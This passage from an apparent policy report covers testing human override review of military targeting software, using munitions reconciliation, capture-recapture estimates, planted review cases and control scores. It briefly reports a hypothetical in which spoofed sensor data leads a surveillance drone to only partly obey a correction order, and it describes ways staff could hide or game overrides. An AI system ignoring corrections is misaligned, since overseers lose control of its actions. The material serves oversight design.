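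The FBI case is the closest civilian parallel to a secret military system. The volume was large, the records were classified, and the people affected could not complain because they did not know. Lawyers from outside the FBI still found the abuses, and a court that could refuse to renew the programme pressed the FBI to fix them. No court has that power over a military campaign. The FBI's staff also worked at desks and could usually wait for a lawyer, which a drone operator often cannot do. Changing the default is easier to copy than the court's oversight. A force could prevent operators from releasing a blocked weapon by habit or by accident, and this would delay an operator in a hurry by a second or two.

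## Testing whether override review works

An official who must accept or reject an override system may find little guidance on how to test it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical targeting programme through the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found no fixed step that requires anyone to verify, before development begins, that human oversight is technically possible.

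The official could use a checklist, with items such as whether the console logs overrides and whether a review office exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests, in which people oversee a system for a set time and researchers count the errors they catch. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Empirical tests cost much more, and their results may not apply in another setting. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because people can justify it afterwards. The official should therefore set the pass marks before the trials begin.

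### Missing records

Before the system enters service, testers can make 300 overrides while they jam links, cut power and destroy drones. If all 300 records reach the reviewers, the true rate of record loss in those conditions is probably below 1 per cent. Testers should also try to fire without creating a record, since a hash chain cannot show that a record was never created.

Once the system is in use, inspectors can compare the log with the munitions a unit has used. Suppose a unit starts the month with 120 missiles, returns four as faulty, and ends with 31. It must have fired or lost the other 85. If the log shows 78 launches, the unit has to account for seven missiles. Someone from outside the unit should count the stock. This check won't catch a launch logged without its override, so inspectors also need to compare some entries with the console's own data.

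Outside reports, such as hospital records, news stories or complaints from residents, can reveal strikes that are missing from the log. Inspectors can also compare these reports with the log to estimate how many strikes appear in neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later estimate the population from the share of marked fish in a new catch.

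Suppose the log shows 40 incidents in a district, outside sources show 25, and 10 are on both lists. The log therefore contains 10 of the 25 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all the others, its 40 incidents are 40 per cent of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

| | In outside sources | Not in outside sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
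| In the log | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not in the log | 15 | 45 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 25 | 75 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 130. But an official doesn't need a precise total to reject the system, because the log is badly incomplete if the 15 incidents found only by outsiders really were strikes by the unit's weapons.

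### Why the estimate is often too low

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This is often false. A strike that kills thirty people attracts journalists, and a unit that expects journalists has more reason to log the strike. Both lists may miss a strike that kills one farmer. The figures below would produce the same counts as before, although the true total is 275.

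| Incidents | True number | In the log | In outside sources | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 25 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Small | 250 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 275 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The overlap consists almost entirely of large incidents, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Inspectors who estimated large and small incidents separately would get 15 × 15 / 9 = 25 large ones and 25 × 10 / 1 = 250 small ones, which are the correct totals. But the estimate for small incidents depends on a single match, and one more match would cut it to 125.

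Records from Iraq show how strongly an incident's size can affect whether a second source records it. *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) compared leaked US military logs with a list of deaths compiled mainly from press reports. It found likely matches for 94.1 per cent of the logged events that killed at least 20 people, but for only 17.4 per cent of single killings. Iraq Body Count, which keeps the press-based list, estimated in *Iraq War Logs* (2010) that the military logs contained 15,000 civilian deaths it had not known about, most of them from incidents that killed one to three people.

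The error can be large even in a country at peace. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) put the figure at about 10,000, assuming that the American lists overlapped in the same way as lists of killings from Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria.

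Inspectors can't measure this dependence with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar methods in medicine, therefore recommends at least three. For strikes, these could be the log, hospital records and reports from residents. At least one list should come from people the force doesn't control. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) found 46 per cent more underreported police killings in US counties where law enforcement can certify the cause of death than in comparable neighbouring counties.

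Some errors push the estimate up instead. If activists look specifically for strikes the force has not acknowledged, the lists will overlap too little. Missed matches have the same effect. If 14 incidents were on both lists but wrong coordinates hid four of the matches, the estimate should have been 71, not 100. Inspectors should therefore grade each match by how certain it is, as Carpenter and colleagues did, and report the estimate with and without the doubtful matches.

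### Bad overrides that reviewers miss

Suppose reviewers fully examine a random 30 of the overrides that the quick screen passed, and find nothing wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the rest are fine. But if 10 per cent of all the unflagged overrides were bad, a random 30 would still contain no bad ones about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5 per cent chance:

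Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 per cent

Among 1,000 unflagged overrides, as many as 95 could be bad. To lower that upper bound from 9.5 to 1 per cent, reviewers would need to check about 300 cases and find no faults. At six hours per case, that would take one person about a year.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise bad overrides. An inspector can test this with planted cases, which are invented override records with a known fault. For example, the operator's reason might say that a school is empty while the video shows pupils getting off a bus. Reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones. If they catch 16 out of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 56 and 94 per cent. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the upper limit from the clean sample of 30 rises from 9.5 to about 12 per cent.

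The inspector should also plant justified overrides, since a reviewer who condemns every override would catch all the bad ones. Old records with one fact changed make the best planted cases, because wholly invented ones may look too neat. The inspector should add planted cases to the review queue but not to the weapon's log, because false entries would weaken the log's value as evidence. The duty officer who can halt attacks should be tested in an exercise, because a false report at other times might lead him to stop a real operation.

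In a double-blind second review, two reviewers judge the same real case. The second doesn't know that a colleague has already judged it, and the first doesn't know which cases will be reviewed again. Capture-recapture then uses the overlap between their findings to estimate how many bad overrides both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 bad overrides in a batch, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. This estimate may be too low, because both reviewers will tend to catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

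### Slow or idle review

The simplest measure of delay is the time from an override to the moment someone first reads the report. An average of these times can mislead if it leaves out reports that nobody has opened. If staff open 60 of 100 reports within an hour and never open the other 40, the average for the opened reports is under an hour. The force should instead publish the share of reports still unopened after an hour, a day and a week.

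An official should also ask what share of reviews closed without evidence from outside the unit, such as another unit's video, a hospital list or a telephone call to a witness. Some reviews don't need outside evidence. For example, a map is enough to show that the software measured the distance to the wrong building. But among reviews of overrides where the operator's reason was that a building was empty, the share should be close to zero.

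The remaining measure is the share of reviews that changed a constraint, the training or someone's role. There is no correct figure, since many overrides will be justified one-off decisions. But if 500 reviews have changed nothing, either the force has no faults to correct or the reviews are ineffective. A recommendation should count only after someone has carried it out. The force should then check whether the same kind of override keeps happening.

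Staff can improve all these numbers without improving the reviews. They can open each report immediately without reading it, telephone a witness who knows nothing, or count a routine email as training. Planted cases help detect this too, because a reviewer who completes the steps without examining the case will miss its faults.

### A low override count

Suppose permissive overrides fall from 40 a month to 10. If engagements also fell by three-quarters, that may fully explain the drop. Otherwise the drop could have several causes, and an official needs other data to tell them apart.

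| Possible cause | What else should change |
|---|---|
| Good conduct | Refusals hold steady, and reviewers find fewer bad overrides without finding more refusals that operators should have overridden |
| Hesitation | Refusals hold steady, but reviewers find more that operators should have overridden |
| Loosened constraints | Refusals fall, and more attacks break the old limits |
| Hidden overrides | More missiles or outside reports fail to match the log, or someone uses the maintenance switch more often |

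To detect hesitation to override, reviewers have to sample the refusals that operators let stand, because reviewing only overrides will miss every case where a patrol needed an override and didn't get one.

Loosening a limit is sometimes justified. If engineers remove 30 closed schools from the protected list, refusals and overrides will both fall, as they should. Reviewers can distinguish this from a reckless change by examining a sample of the attacks that the old limit would have blocked. A drop in overrides can also have several causes at once, so evidence of better conduct doesn't rule out hidden overrides.

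### Scores for human control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score, a single number for how well people control military AI agents that plan and act by themselves. The score is the lowest of six measures, each running from 0 to 1, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. The measures include whether the agents interpret orders as the operator meant them, whether they change their behaviour when corrected, and how recently the operator checked their state. If the score is below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and the incident must be reviewed.

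In Sahoo's invented example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64, and then to 0.58 when one drone only partly obeys an order to ignore the false target.

None of the six measures covers the logging or review of human overrides. The score depends partly on how well the agents obey, so a drone that promptly followed a reckless operator's override could score highly. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real data, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the agents less useful.

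In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) rate cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including audit, and take a weighted average. A weapon gets full marks for audit if its operators keep a log of each action and a body outside the unit can review it. But audit has a weight of only 0.10, so a weapon with no log and full marks for everything else would score 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875 that they calculate for a target with an 85 per cent chance of being civilian. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem with averages and say that each quality needs its own check. Even then, a weapon could get full marks for audit without an outside body ever reviewing its log.

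The paper describes its weights as "illustrative, not fitted". The only system that passed was a hypothetical one, which the paper scored at 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model, using the same criteria, scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail. The close agreement among the runs doesn't settle whether their score is right.

To calibrate either index, researchers would have to score many missions and then have reviewers who hadn't seen the scores judge how well people had controlled the weapons. If missions above 0.8 had as many serious failures as those below 0.6, the index would be useless. Until researchers have done this calibration, an official should look at the separate measures and not accept or reject a system on its total score.

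### An experiment on deterrence

The checks so far can show that records arrive and that reviewers read them well, but not that reporting prevents bad overrides, as Arkin expected. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they warn that having overseers in place doesn't guarantee this. Testing directly whether reporting prevents bad overrides requires comparing crews who expect their overrides to be reported with similar crews who don't.

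An armed force could run this comparison in a simulator, for example by randomly dividing 160 two-person crews into two equal groups. It would tell one group that the system will immediately send every permissive override to reviewers, who will question the crew about it. It would tell the other group that no reviewer will see its overrides and that the data is only for research. Both statements must be true, because crews will soon hear if reviewers never question anyone in the first group.

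Each crew faces eight refusals by the software during its missions. Four are correct, for instance because people are still inside a clinic. The other four are wrong, and soldiers will die unless the crew overrides them. The crew can tell which are which by checking the available evidence. Some refusals allow two minutes to check and others only ten seconds. Researchers record every decision, how long it took and which files the crew opened.

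Suppose crews without reports override 30 per cent of correct refusals. An experiment of this size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 18 per cent among crews with reports, if decisions by the same crew are only moderately alike. It would probably miss a much smaller effect, so finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that reports are useless.

The wrong refusals matter just as much. Suppose reporting also reduces the share of wrong refusals that are overridden from 80 to 70 per cent. To judge whether reporting is worthwhile, an official would need to know how often the software is wrong in the field, as well as the result of the experiment. If the software refuses 1,000 attacks and is right about 900 of them, reporting prevents 108 unjustified overrides and 10 justified ones. If it is right about only 100, reporting prevents 12 unjustified overrides and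 90 justified ones.

Researchers could look at which files the crews opened to help explain any change. If crews with reports checked more evidence and made fewer bad overrides, that would support Arkin's account of how deterrence works. If they checked no more evidence than the other crews but overrode less often in every case, they were probably just avoiding trouble. With more crews, researchers could add a group whose reports go to an outside inspector instead of its own commander, to test whether the recipient matters.

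Crews in a simulator face no real danger, and they also know that researchers are watching. This may make even the group without reports more careful, which would hide part of the reports' effect. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, since new software or new staff could change the result.

Leaving real overrides unreviewed for the sake of an experiment would be wrong, but a force could test immediate reports by introducing them gradually. For example, twelve brigades could all log their overrides from the start, and two brigades a month, chosen at random, could begin sending immediate reports. Reviewers would eventually judge every override without knowing whether the crew had expected an immediate report. This would test only the effect of reporting immediately, because every crew would know that someone would eventually read the log. If the whole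 force made about two unjustified overrides a day, the trial would probably detect a fall of half within six months, but not a fall of a tenth.
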